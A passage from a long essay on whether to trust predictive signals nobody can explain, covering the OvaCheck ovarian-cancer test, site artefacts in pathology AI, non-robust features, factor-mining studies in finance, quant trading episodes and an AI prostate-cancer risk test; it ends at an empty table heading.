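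In *Importance of communication between producers and consumers of publicly available experimental data*, Liotta, Lowenthal and colleagues (2005) argued that critics could have avoided wrong conclusions by talking to the people who produced the data. They conceded that the field had no standard procedure for comparing laboratories.

Neither side could show from these spectra whether blood carries a usable signal of early ovarian cancer. Baggerly and colleagues called the low-mass finding "indeterminate" once randomisation was in doubt, and they blamed the experimental design, not the technology. But the original team claimed near-perfect detection, so it needed data that could rule out the laboratory as the source of the pattern.

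### OvaCheck

Meanwhile, Correlogic was preparing a commercial test, OvaCheck, with two large laboratory companies, Quest Diagnostics and LabCorp. According to Citeline's *Controversies in Proteomics*, the test's backers reasoned that a test this good at detecting cancer could be accepted even if nobody understood the biochemistry.

The FDA stepped in before the launch. In February 2004, Gutman told the company in *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004) that his office had no record of reviewing such a test. In March, Gutman and Yost's *Letter to Quest Diagnostics* (2004) asked for a meeting to settle which rules applied, and the FDA (2004) sent LabCorp a matching letter. Correlogic argued that ordinary oversight of clinical laboratories was enough, but the FDA's *Letter to Correlogic Systems, Inc* (2004), dated 12 July, classed the OvaCheck software as a medical device that needed approval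 for safety and effectiveness before sale.

The July letter concerned the legal status of the software and made no finding about whether the pattern was an artefact. The reanalysis couldn't settle whether OvaCheck relied on an artefact either, because the commercial test used different instruments and sample handling. Peter Levine, Correlogic's president and an author of the 2002 paper, told MDedge that the earlier work was "just a proof-of-concept study" and that nobody had claimed it was a test. The company had not released any data from its own validation.

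The Gray Sheet's *PMA Required For OvaCheck Software, FDA Tells Correlogic* reported that Correlogic first planned to avoid regulation by moving the software out of the partner laboratories and doing the analysis itself. It never launched that version in the United States and switched to identified molecules instead. Amonkar, Bertenshaw and colleagues (2009), in *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Multivariate Index Assay for Ovarian Cancer*, described a panel of 11 markers, including CA125. This time the Correlogic researchers generally alternated cancer and control samples in the running order. They also checked whether the same methods could "predict" how long a sample had been in the freezer, and found that the methods could not do so reliably.

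One of the 11 markers was myoglobin, a protein that doctors associate with muscle damage. Its level didn't differ significantly between the women with cancer and the others, yet it helped the combined score. Amonkar and colleagues couldn't say what part it played in the disease, but myoglobin was still a named feature, and a laboratory could measure it with a standard test and compare the result with anyone else's.

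A later version of OvaCheck combined CA125 with seven other markers. Yip, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Comprehensive Serum Profiling for the Discovery of Epithelial Ovarian Cancer Biomarkers*, reported that in a blinded study the test detected 81.1% of cancers and correctly ruled out cancer in 85.4% of women without it. These figures are lower than those from 2002, but the task was harder. The new test was for women who already had symptoms, and benign conditions are more difficult to tell from cancer than good health is.

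Correlogic received approval to sell an eight-protein version of OvaCheck in Europe, according to The Gray Sheet's *Correlogic's OvaCheck*, and looked for a distributor. The company filed for bankruptcy in July 2010. In Vermillion and Correlogic Systems' *Asset Purchase Agreement* (2011), it agreed to sell its whole ovarian cancer business for $435,000.

### What a held-out test can miss

The masked test in 2002 ruled out luck, a real risk with 15,200 values to choose from and only 100 training samples.

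But the new samples had gone through the same laboratory in the same experiment. A held-out test can't detect a flaw that the held-out cases share with the training cases, and here it made matters worse by counting the 16 oddly processed samples as successes. Applying the pattern to another dataset was more revealing, because the five values from the second dataset failed on the third. Researchers could see this failure without knowing what the values stood for.

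Even a second dataset can mislead if it is too easy a test. Baggerly and colleagues needed two checks to show that the 18 values only seemed to carry over. They compared the values with random ones and looked at the direction of each effect. Any institution can run both checks on features it can't name.

The value at 2.79, by contrast, would have passed a held-out test on the third dataset, so somebody had to ask what the number was. Rejecting it didn't require naming a molecule, only knowing how the machine works and where on the scale it can't measure proteins. An analyst can know how a feature was produced without having a name for it or an explanation of why it predicts.

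Naming the proteins behind the pattern would still have helped. Baggerly and colleagues call the 2002 approach a "black box" that has to rely entirely on reproducing the result in other laboratories and at other times. If the test had identified its proteins, another laboratory could have measured them with a different technology, such as antibodies, and a fault in the mass spectrometer would not have affected those measurements. The posted data also made the proteins harder to identify, because the mass scale matched the machine's factory settings and was off by 2.5% to 3.9% near the largest peak. Anyone who looked up a molecule by its listed weight could have found the wrong one.

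The easiest remedy, before any of this, is for the laboratory to run cancer and control samples in random order, so that a drifting machine affects both groups alike. Ransohoff (2005), in *Bias as a threat to the validity of cancer molecular-marker research*, used the ovarian test as a prominent example and argued that researchers have to use a study's design, conduct and reporting to show that it is not biased.

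### Slides that reveal their hospital

Randomising is harder when the data already exist. Many medical image models learn from archived tissue slides that hospitals collected over years, with each hospital using its own dyes and scanners.

In *The Impact of Site-Specific Digital Histology Signatures on Deep Learning Model Accuracy and Bias*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) studied slides from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive. A neural network could easily identify which hospital had submitted a slide, even after the usual colour corrections. Survival, mutations and tumour stage also varied between hospitals. A model could therefore appear to predict a patient's prognosis from the tissue when it was partly identifying the hospital.

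Suppose a specialist centre and a local hospital each send in 1,000 slides, and 60% of the centre's tumours are advanced, compared with 20% of the local hospital's. A program that recognises only which hospital a slide came from can label all the centre's slides "advanced" and all the local hospital's "not advanced". It will be right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for always answering "not advanced". If the analysts hold back a random fifth of the slides, the program will score about 70% on those too, but it will have no basis for labelling slides from a third hospital.

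Howard and colleagues found that the usual random split of slides into training and test sets could make models look better than they were. They recommended keeping all of a hospital's slides in the same set, so that no model is tested on a hospital it trained on. They also found that the hospital signature could reveal a patient's ethnicity.

Later models learn their features by self-supervision from huge numbers of slides, but the more varied data has not so far removed the hospital's influence. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined the embeddings from ten such models. Among each image's nearest neighbours, they counted those with the same type of tissue from a different hospital and those with a different type of tissue from the same hospital. The same-tissue count was larger for only one of the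 ten models, and only slightly. When classifiers built on the embeddings got a cancer type wrong, the errors tended to depend on which hospital the image came from.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 20 models and slides from 34 medical centres. Every model had this kind of weakness to some degree, some much less than others. Correcting the embeddings afterwards reduced the resulting diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them.

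An embedding that contains information about which hospital a sample came from can still be useful, since it also contains information about the tissue. The danger is that if cancer is more common at one hospital in the training data, a classifier can use the hospital signature to predict cancer, and nobody reading a list of unnamed numbers will notice.

### Patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) presents strong evidence against assuming that a feature is an artefact if it means nothing to an expert, a rule that the ovarian test might suggest.

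An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to fool a classifier, often too slightly for people to notice. In a famous case, a network recognised a picture of a panda but labelled the altered picture a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers assumed that such networks were responding to meaningless noise.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They first trained a network in the normal way. Then, for each training photograph, they picked a category at random, altered the picture very slightly until the network assigned it to that category, and changed the label to match. A photograph that anyone would see as a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a second network from scratch on these pictures alone, then tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

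The labels in the new training set look random to a person, so someone who learned from them could only guess and would score 10%. The second network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original photographs.

In a tougher version, each category was always relabelled as the same wrong one, so every dog might be labelled a frog. A learner that relied on what people can see would then call dogs frogs in the test and get almost everything wrong. The network still scored 43.7%. On larger photographs from a subset of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% in the first version and 64.4% in the tougher one.

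The imperceptible alterations must therefore have carried information about real cats and dogs. Ilyas and colleagues call them *non-robust features* because they help predict the right label, but a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. In a second experiment, the researchers built training pictures with these features largely removed. Networks trained on these pictures were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs.

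The researcher Eric Wallace objected that the second network was learning indirectly from the first, which had seen the correct labels. The philosopher Cameron Buckner recounts in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) that Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that it didn't affect their conclusion, because the correct information could have reached the second network only through the non-robust features.

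The result shows that the features aren't flukes of particular pictures. But the test and training photographs came from the same collections, so a feature that reflected a quirk in how somebody assembled a collection would pass the same test, as the ovarian test illustrates.

### When an artefact is usable

Buckner argues that the debate over these features wrongly treated them as either real patterns or random noise, and left out a third possibility, that they are artefacts. He describes artefacts as systematic, repeatable patterns that arise when an instrument or processing method interacts with the world. They can carry real information and still mislead anyone who doesn't know where they come from.

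A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes. A naive listener might conclude that the driver changed the note. Someone who knows about the Doppler effect can use the same shift to work out the train's speed, and weather forecasters use the effect to measure how fast rain is moving.

Buckner's second example comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. On a heart trace, the overshoot could help locate the phases of a beat. But a technician who read its height as the heart's voltage and used it to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake. Only someone who knows where the overshoot comes from can tell which use is safe.

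In a longer draft, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner gives an example from his own life. When he was working in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably set off the visual disturbance that comes with some migraines. He never had the disturbance anywhere else in the country, so it was a perfect sign that he was in that forest. But his own brain produced it, and a drug to prevent migraines would have stopped it without changing the forest.

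Buckner doesn't think every feature that people can't perceive is an artefact. Some birds, for example, see colours that humans can't, and the patterns in their feathers are real. To identify artefacts, he suggests finding out which network designs produce which features, and analysing the same data with several methods. A feature that appears with several methods is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

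That last check catches artefacts of the algorithm, but not those already in the data. Baggerly and colleagues used simple statistics where the original team had used a genetic algorithm, and both teams found cancers and controls easy to separate in the third dataset. The problem was in the spectra, so it affected every method applied to them.

Buckner's standard also explains why the hospital signature is sometimes harmless. If a specialist centre sees more advanced tumours, knowing that a slide came from there is useful information about the patient, as long as the centre keeps seeing the same kinds of patients. An analyst who knows this can enter the hospital as a named column and decide whether to use it. A laboratory could also monitor the reading at 2.79 to check whether two batches of samples were handled the same way, even though the reading can't diagnose cancer.

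## What has trading on unexplained signals shown?

Trading firms have acted on machine-found patterns for decades, and somebody records the profit or loss on every trade. Those records, and the research on them, offer a way to check whether a pattern lasts longer when someone can explain it.

Most of the research concerns *factor investing*, which means choosing shares by a characteristic that predicts returns across many companies. A well-known factor is book-to-market, a company's value in its own accounts divided by its value on the stock market. Once a year, an investor ranks all companies by this ratio, buys the top tenth and sells the bottom tenth short (borrows the shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less). Market-wide rises and falls roughly cancel out, leaving the investor with the difference between the two groups' returns, which researchers quote in basis points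 (hundredths of a percent) per month.

These differences are small and noisy. Suppose a portfolio earned an average of 50 basis points a month over 20 years, with monthly returns typically about 350 points above or below that average. The standard error of the average is 350 ÷ √240, or about 23 points. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the *t-statistic*, here about 2.2. Researchers traditionally consider a t-statistic above 2 notable, because a worthless signal produces one that far from zero only about 5% of the time.

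### How many flukes to expect

The 5% significance test was meant for one signal at a time. Using it on many signals creates the *multiple-testing problem*. If an analyst tests 29,315 signals and none of them is real, about 1,470 will still pass, each with a history that looks respectable.

In 2016, the economists Campbell Harvey, Yan Liu and Heqing Zhu counted more than 300 factors that researchers had reported, and proposed that any new one have a t-statistic above 3. Only about 80 of the 29,315 worthless signals would pass that threshold. An analyst who wanted no more than a 5% chance of accepting even one of them would need a t-statistic of about 4.8. But a high threshold also rejects real signals. The portfolio with a t-statistic of 2.2 would have to keep up its average return for another 17 years to reach 3.

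Another filter is to ask why a signal should work. Harvey, Liu and Zhu would accept a lower t-statistic for a factor derived from theory than for one found by searching. In a 2019 protocol for testing trading strategies, Rob Arnott, Harvey and Harry Markowitz recommended that researchers have an economic rationale before they look at the data, since people can invent a story for almost any result afterwards. Marcos López de Prado argued in 2023 that factor researchers should go further and state a causal mechanism that others can test.

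An example with invented numbers shows why a rationale might help. Suppose 1 in 10 signals with a good rationale is real, compared with 1 in 100 of the rest, and that real signals pass the 5% test 80% of the time, while false ones pass 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 signals with a good rationale, 80 real ones and 45 flukes pass, so 64% of those that pass are real. Out of 1,000 signals without one, 8 real ones and about 50 flukes pass, so only 14% are real. This difference depends on the assumption that signals with a good rationale are ten times as likely to be real.

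### The journals against brute force

Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022, last revised December 2025) tested that assumption in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* by comparing signals from finance journals with signals a computer had found by brute force.

They started with 242 quantities, nearly all of them lines from company accounts, such as inventories or long-term debt. Of these, 65 were positive often enough to divide by. The computer divided each of the 242 by each of the 65, then did the same with the yearly change in each quantity. That made 31,460 ratios, or 29,315 without the redundant ones, and nobody checked whether any of them made economic sense.

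Chen and colleagues started with 212 predictors from the journals. They dropped some that they couldn't reproduce well or follow for long enough, and kept at most two per paper, which left 173. For each one, they selected every mined ratio that had a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 over the years the original paper had studied. If a ratio had predicted low returns, they swapped the buying and selling sides.

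About 6,000 ratios passed each time. Chance alone would produce about 1,470, so roughly a quarter could be flukes. Because the ratios overlap, the number of flukes in any one period could be well above or below that. The researchers then followed both sets of signals through the years after the original paper's data ended.

About half of the predictability survived for both published and mined signals. In an earlier version of the paper, a published signal that had earned 100 basis points a month went on to earn 53, and a mined one 51. In the December 2025 version, the figures are 56% for published signals and 50% to 51% for mined ones, a gap within the margin of error, according to *The Emperor Has No Alpha*, a commentary by the trader Varma.

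Even the most famous predictors had no clear advantage over mined ratios. For each predictor, Chen and colleagues chose mined ratios that had done about as well in the original data. The table gives later returns in basis points per month. The figures for company size come from Varma.

| Published predictor | Its later return | Later return of similar mined ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market | 61 | 65 |
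| Momentum (buying recent winners) | 72 | 52 |
| Company size | 15 | 42 |

The search also found ideas that economists published only later. When Chen and colleagues ran it on only the data from 1963 to 1980, the 20 best numerators all fitted themes from the journals, such as company investment, share issues and inventory growth. Most papers on these themes appeared in the 1990s and 2000s.

### Did the explanations help?

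The researchers sorted the 173 predictors by the explanation each original paper gave. They classed 34 as based on risk, meaning that the shares earn more because they expose their owners to some danger that investors dislike. Another 105 were based on mispricing, meaning that investors make a mistake. The remaining 34 were agnostic. The paper on company size, for example, concluded that the effect exists but "it is not at all clear why it exists".

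In the March 2025 version, risk-based predictors lost about 66% of their return after the original sample, and the others lost about 43%. There were too few risk-based predictors to be confident that they did worse than the rest, but they clearly faded too. Economists had good reason to expect them to last, because publishing a risk doesn't remove it, whereas investors can stop making a mistake once it becomes public.

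Having a mathematical model behind a predictor didn't help either. Only 24 of the predictors came with one, and the more elaborate the model, the less of the return remained on average. One of the most elaborate explained why companies that own a lot of real estate should be riskier and so have higher returns. It was a model of a whole economy, solved on a computer and matched to many features of the real one. From 2005 to 2023, the real estate predictor earned 8 basis points a month.

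Only the agnostic group showed any sign of an advantage, and Chen and colleagues call even that modest. Varma goes too far in concluding that "the patterns that persist are precisely the ones that resist explanation". A paper is agnostic if its author didn't commit to an explanation, but the pattern may still have one. Many of the agnostic predictors also use past returns, which the mined accounting ratios leave out, and several of these return-based predictors have done well.

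The study is evidence against the invented numbers above. Signals with a published rationale were not noticeably more likely to last, possibly because reviewers accepted explanations that fitted the data but had little to do with why the shares rose. A correct explanation might still be valuable, but peer review, which took an average of five years for these papers, wasn't a reliable way to find one.

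### Why the mining worked

Harvey had once suggested a more ridiculous search, forming portfolios from the letters in companies' ticker symbols (for example, buying all stocks with tickers starting with A and selling all those with tickers starting with Q). Chen and colleagues built 3,160 such portfolios and selected the winners in the same way. Those winners earned about zero after the original sample ended.

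A standard formula accounts for the difference. Suppose the true returns of the signals in a pool follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and chance adds an error with standard deviation σ to each measured average. Then the best guess for a signal's future return is

measured return × τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).

In the example above, σ was about 23 basis points with 20 years of data. If τ is also 23 basis points, half of the measured return should survive. For ticker letters, τ is zero, so none of it should. The formula doesn't include the number of signals in the pool, and the simple model in Chen and colleagues' paper also implies that the amount of mining doesn't matter. The strict thresholds make more sense for an analyst who doesn't know whether the pool resembles accounting ratios or ticker letters.

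Economists still disagree about how many of the signals in the pools are false. In 2020, Harvey and Liu estimated that nearly all discoveries from mining data like these were false. Chen and colleagues argued in a 2024 talk that this estimate came from misinterpreting the statistical method, and the later returns support their view.

Their result is only a limited defence of unexplained signals, because choosing the data took economic knowledge even though the computer used none. Someone chose accounting data over ticker symbols, and investors had been picking shares by their accounts since at least the 1930s.

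The returns are also weaker than they used to be. The 20 best numerators from before 1981 showed no average decline in returns between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they earned only 40% as much as in the original period. Some economists attribute such declines to faster trading over the internet, and others to investors reading the journals. The data are too noisy to show which explanation is right, because even a five-year average has a standard error of about 45 basis points. The researchers also caution, in a December 2025 conclusion that the blogger himaginary (2026) reproduces, that they tested signals one at a time, whereas many investors combine them.

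Some of the profits would have been hard to collect because much of the return came from small companies, whose shares are usually expensive to trade in bulk. An investor could profit from the mined strategies with the lowest past returns by buying the stocks they sold and selling the stocks they bought. These strategies kept 83% of their return the following year when every company counted equally, but 43% when companies were weighted by size.

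Most importantly, all 29,315 ratios have names with a clear meaning, such as "change in inventories divided by last year's assets." The comparison is therefore evidence about acting on unexplained features, but not about acting on features that are also unnamed.

### Factors that nobody named

Finance also has patterns that nobody can name. An analyst can apply principal component analysis to a table of monthly returns with one column per share. Each resulting component is a portfolio, because its weights set how much of each share to buy or sell short. The first component usually moves with the whole market and is easy to name. Later ones tend to be long lists of positive and negative weights that nobody can summarise.

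In 2020, Serhiy Kozak, Stefan Nagel and Shrihari Santosh compared principal components with named factors on held-out data. A small number of principal components accounted well for which shares earn more on average, but models with only a few named factors, such as the four- and five-factor models economists commonly use, did not.

Ordinary components treat a share as if it never changed, although a small, fast-growing company may be large and slow ten years later. *Instrumented principal component analysis*, which Bryan Kelly, Seth Pruitt and Yinan Su introduced in 2019, calculates a share's sensitivity to each unnamed factor from its current characteristics, such as size and recent return:

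return of a share = b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + noise

where the f's are the factors and each b is a weighted sum of the share's characteristics. A handful of these factors accounted for average returns better than the leading named models, including in out-of-sample tests. Shihao Gu, Kelly and Dacheng Xiu then replaced the weighted sums with an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. In 2021 they reported that its out-of-sample errors were far smaller than those of other leading factor models.

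In these tests, restricting the model to a short list of named factors made it less accurate. The unnamed factors were still partly interpretable, because the sensitivities to them came from named characteristics. As with anxiety and loss of pleasure in the depression example, someone could rotate these factors without changing the predictions. An investor who holds the best combination of the five would end up with the same portfolio, so they don't need to know what any one factor represents.

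### Twelve thousand random features

The most heated recent dispute concerns a model that predicts whether the whole US stock market will rise, using features that nobody could name because they came from a random-number generator. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) recounts that Welch and Goyal questioned in 2008 whether the usual economic indicators could predict the market out of sample, and that researchers responded with increasingly large models.

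Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that larger was better, even with more parameters than observations. Their model takes 15 variables, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, and adds them up with random weights. Two of its features are then

sin(2(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₅x₁₅)) and cos(2(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₅x₁₅)).

Repeating this with 6,000 sets of weights gives 12,000 features. In the most striking version, the model learned from only the last 12 months of returns. With 12,000 coefficients and 12 data points, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit those months perfectly, and the method picks the set with the smallest coefficients. The model still did well at deciding when to hold shares in months it had not seen.

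Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the model was doing. Whenever a regression like this has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns it was trained on, here the last 12. The weight on each month depends on how similar its 15 variables were to today's. For a month at distance d from the present, the similarity is close to

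e^(−2d²)

so it is 0.82 when d² is 0.1 and 0.14 when d² is 1. (The actual weights also adjust for how similar the past months are to each other.) Variables like the dividend ratio change slowly, so the months most like this one are nearly always the latest ones. The model therefore bets that recent gains will continue, which is momentum, and it bets more when the variables have been calm. It would do this whether or not momentum had ever made money.

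To test this, Nagel altered the market's history so that gains tended to reverse. A model that had learned momentum from the data should now have learned the opposite, but this one kept following momentum and lost money. He also scrambled the 15 variables to remove most of their predictive information while preserving their slow movement and their calm and volatile periods. The strategy's results hardly changed.

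In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the model an intercept, so that it could start from the average past return and use the features only to improve on it. No version beat the historical average alone. They also point out that the number of features is a poor measure of complexity. A model with 1,000 features and a heavy penalty on large coefficients can have an effective complexity of about one parameter, while an unpenalised model with 15 features has 16.

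Malamud and Kelly, who worked on the original research, write in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025) that the challenges "have little bearing" on their theory or findings. Didisheim, Ke and colleagues also report in *Complexity in Factor Pricing Models* that models with a huge number of factors explain differences between shares much better than simpler ones. Nagel thinks his criticism applies only partly to those models, because a model given data on thousands of shares every month may have enough to learn something. His reversal test is strong evidence against the 12-month market-timing version, but it doesn't settle the broader claim about large models.

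Another objection matters more to economists than to traders. *AQR's Hard to Believe Study Spurs Clash*, a press report reposted by climateerinvest (2025), quotes the Stanford economist Jonathan Berk calling the approach "virtually useless" because its predictions reveal nothing about what drives returns. An investor might not mind that, but one who believed the model had found 12,000 subtle patterns would have been wrong about what they owned. Nagel found this by working through the arithmetic, without naming any feature. An investor who knows his result could buy momentum more cheaply and look up how it has done in past crises.

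### How firms decided

People who defend trading without explanations usually cite Renaissance Technologies, the firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Peter Brown, later its chief executive, argued that rivals would long ago have traded away any strong signal that made sense. "There are signals that you can't understand, but they're there," he said, in a passage Varma quotes from Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market*.

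Zuckerman reports that Renaissance's researchers felt more comfortable with a signal when they could connect it to some plausible behaviour. They would trade on an odd combination of volume and past prices, but not on ticker symbols that start with A. Chen and colleagues later drew a similar distinction between accounting ratios and ticker letters in their experiment. Researchers can judge whether a signal comes from data that could plausibly matter without knowing why the signal works.

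Man Group, a London investment company, was more cautious. Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017) reports that the company's engineers built a system around 2012 that found profitable trades in simulations. The firm normally moved promising ideas into real trading within weeks. But the engineers couldn't explain this system's trades, and Luke Ellis, then on the executive committee, knew that "I can't tell you why" would not satisfy clients when the system lost their money. The firm kept it in testing until 2014.

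Then a portfolio manager, Nick Granger, gave the AI a small amount of money to trade, then gradually more, and it made a profit at each step. By 2015, AI was contributing about half the profits of one of Man's biggest funds while controlling only a small share of its assets. Engineers capped the AI's positions, a person checked unusual trades before they went through, and a diagnostic tool helped the engineers work out afterwards why it had made certain decisions. The fund gained almost 15% in the three years to June 2017, nearly double the industry average. But an index of 12 funds that used AI had failed to beat the US stock market since 2011, so Man's success wasn't typical.

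In 2025, AQR co-founder Cliff Asness said his firm was "surrendering more to the machines" and acting on patterns its researchers sometimes couldn't explain. In April 2026, the Financial Times' *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI* reported that Lueck, co-founder of Aspect Capital, found Asness persuasive but would not follow him. Lueck doesn't want his name on a position if he has no idea why the computer took it. He wants "some kind of hypothesis", and he wants his researchers to think about what they are studying before they ask a machine to find relationships. His speciality, following market trends, is based on the hypothesis that investors tend to herd into and out of the same trades.

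Asness acknowledged that his choice was easier to defend because AQR had just had a good spell, and that it would probably be harder to explain to investors in a bad one. Bad spells are common even when nothing is wrong. A signal with a true average return of 50 basis points a month and the usual monthly swings of 350 will lose money in about 31% of years and over about 13% of five-year periods. After a losing year, its owner can't tell from the returns alone whether the signal has stopped working or the loss was just bad luck. An explanation gives them something else to check. Lueck, for example, could look at whether investors are still herding.

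An explanation can also lead someone to keep trading on a signal that has stopped working. The real-estate predictor had an unusually thorough explanation and still earned almost nothing for 18 years.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, many funds that picked shares by computer lost large sums, although the US market ended the week slightly up. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They had no access to the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which buys shares that did badly the day before and sells short those that did well.

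The strategy lost about 6.9% from Tuesday to Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. It had earned an average of only 0.13% a day that year, and many funds borrowed heavily to magnify such small returns. A fund with four dollars of purchases and four dollars of short sales for every dollar of its own would have lost about a quarter of its money by Thursday evening. It would have ended about 7% down if it held on through Friday, but would have missed the recovery if it sold everything on Thursday to limit its losses.

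Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. A fund closing its positions sells the shares it owns and buys back those it has sold short, which moves prices against every other fund with the same positions. Some of those funds then have to cut their own positions, and the losses spread. The Friday rebound fits this account, since it suggests that forced selling had distorted prices.

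No backtest of a signal would have revealed this danger, because past returns don't show how many other funds now hold the same positions or how much they have borrowed. Understanding the signal would not have been enough either. Many of the strategies that lost money were well known and had textbook explanations, and their popularity contributed to the losses.

Brown's argument suggests that a signal nobody understands should be safer here, because fewer rivals will have found it. That may often be true, but Nagel's analysis shows how it can fail. A fund that traded on 12,000 random features might have thought its strategy was unique, when it was really trading momentum along with many others. A fund can check for this by comparing its daily returns with those of popular strategies, even if it can't name its features. The comparison won't reveal overlap with rivals who keep their strategies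 secret.

Newer systems might make the overlap worse. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England warned in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, that trading by neural networks could make markets more efficient in good times but also more brittle and correlated. Lopez-Lira, one of the economists behind the mining study, has found "very strange, correlated trading behaviour" in strategies that language models generate, according to Risk.net's *Academic warns of systemic risk from AI-powered trading*. Markus Brunnermeier argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026) that if AI agents trade on rules that people can't translate into their own concepts, prices will become harder for everyone else to interpret. A firm that looks only at its own profits has little reason to consider that effect on others.

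### Why trading is a special case

Trading firms can often find out quickly whether a signal works. If a signal wins 51% of its bets, and wins and losses are the same size, it takes about 10,000 independent bets for the average profit to reach two standard errors. A firm that places one bet per trading day would need 40 years, while a firm that places 1,000 a day would need two weeks. This helps explain why a fast trader like Renaissance could rely on statistics alone, while a fund that trades once a year could not. But the bets have to be independent, and in August 2007 thousands of them lost money at the same time.

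Firms can also start with a small trial and end it if it goes badly. Granger could put a little money into Man's system, see what happened and take it out, risking only that money. A hospital can start with a few patients, but it can't undo an operation that harms one of them. A trading position is easy to reverse only if other people aren't trying to get out of the same one.

The other difference is that rivals copy what works. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, the strategy's return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% a day in 2007. As more firms trade on a pattern, their buying pushes up the price of the shares it favours, until little profit remains. A firm therefore has a reason to act before it has an explanation, because the signal may be gone by the time it finds one. A blood marker that indicates cancer will keep doing so however many hospitals use it, so a hospital that waits for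 an explanation doesn't risk losing the signal, although some patients may miss out in the meantime.

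## What happened when unnamed markers reached patients?

Doctors can't undo a treatment as easily as a trading firm can close a position, so they need good evidence before they start. The prostate cancer test from the American company Artera has some of the strongest evidence among unnamed markers in medicine.

The test is for men whose cancer hasn't spread beyond the prostate. Many of them have radiotherapy, and doctors often add several months of hormone therapy, which deprives the tumour of testosterone. This lowers the risk of metastasis (spread to distant parts of the body), but it can cause hot flushes, impotence, and loss of muscle and bone. Most men who have radiotherapy alone never develop metastases, so a test that picked out the men who need hormone therapy could spare the others its side effects.

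### From a biopsy slide to a risk score

The method comes from *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022). A laboratory scans the stained biopsy slides, and software cuts the images into squares of 256 by 256 pixels. A neural network then learns by self-supervision, training to recognize which altered copies of the squares came from the same original. It gets no labels showing what a gland looks like or which patients' cancers later spread.

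After training, the network converts each square into 128 numbers, and the software averages these across all of a man's squares to give 128 numbers per man. Nobody designed any of them to measure something a pathologist would recognise.

The second stage is the first to use patient outcomes. It trains a collection of decision trees on past patients to calculate a risk score from the 128 numbers, the patient's age, tumour stage, PSA level (a blood marker) and three versions of the Gleason score, the grade a pathologist gives the tumour by eye.

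Esteva and colleagues used slides from 5,654 men in five randomised trials and held back a fifth of the data for testing. For metastasis within five years, the model had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the three standard risk groups. The AUC is roughly the chance that a score ranks a man whose cancer spreads above one whose cancer doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. For overall survival, the model's AUC was only 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the risk groups. *Optimizing clinical risk stratification of localized prostate cancer*, a review, puts the gains at 0.02 to 0.14 and notes that the model was compared only with the risk groups, which are fairly crude.

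The held-back men came from the same trials as the others, so testing the score on them was not external validation. Researchers have since applied the score to 1,797 men from CHHiP, a separate radiotherapy trial with a median follow-up of 14.3 years. It still separated men at high, intermediate and low risk, according to ecancer's *ASCO GU 2026* (2026).

### Which men benefit from hormones?

An accurate risk score isn't enough for a doctor to decide whom to treat. *A Leap Forward in Prostate Cancer Care* (Sayyid and Klaassen, 2023) distinguishes a *prognostic* test, which forecasts how patients will do regardless of treatment, from a *predictive* test, which identifies the patients who benefit from a particular treatment. Suppose a score perfectly identifies the men whose cancer will spread, but hormone therapy helps none of them. The score would have an AUC of 1 but wouldn't help a doctor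 decide who should get hormone therapy.

Ordinary hospital records are a poor guide to who benefits from hormones, because doctors give them to the men who look worse. Suppose hormones halve the risk of metastasis, and doctors give them to men who would otherwise have a 20% risk but not to men with an 8% risk. The treated men end up with a 10% risk and the untreated men with 8%, so a helpful treatment looks harmful. A randomised trial assigns hormones at random, so treated and untreated men with the same score should be alike, on average, in everything else.

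Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, retrained the second stage to estimate how much each man would benefit from a short course of hormone therapy. They set the cut-off so that about a third of men would be "positive". Then they locked the model and gave it to two statisticians, who tested it on stored slides from 1,594 men. These men had joined a trial between 1994 and 2001 that randomly assigned them to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Spratt and colleagues call the statisticians independent, although both worked for Artera, which helped fund the study.

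| Marker | Men | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | Metastasis within 15 years, with hormones | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
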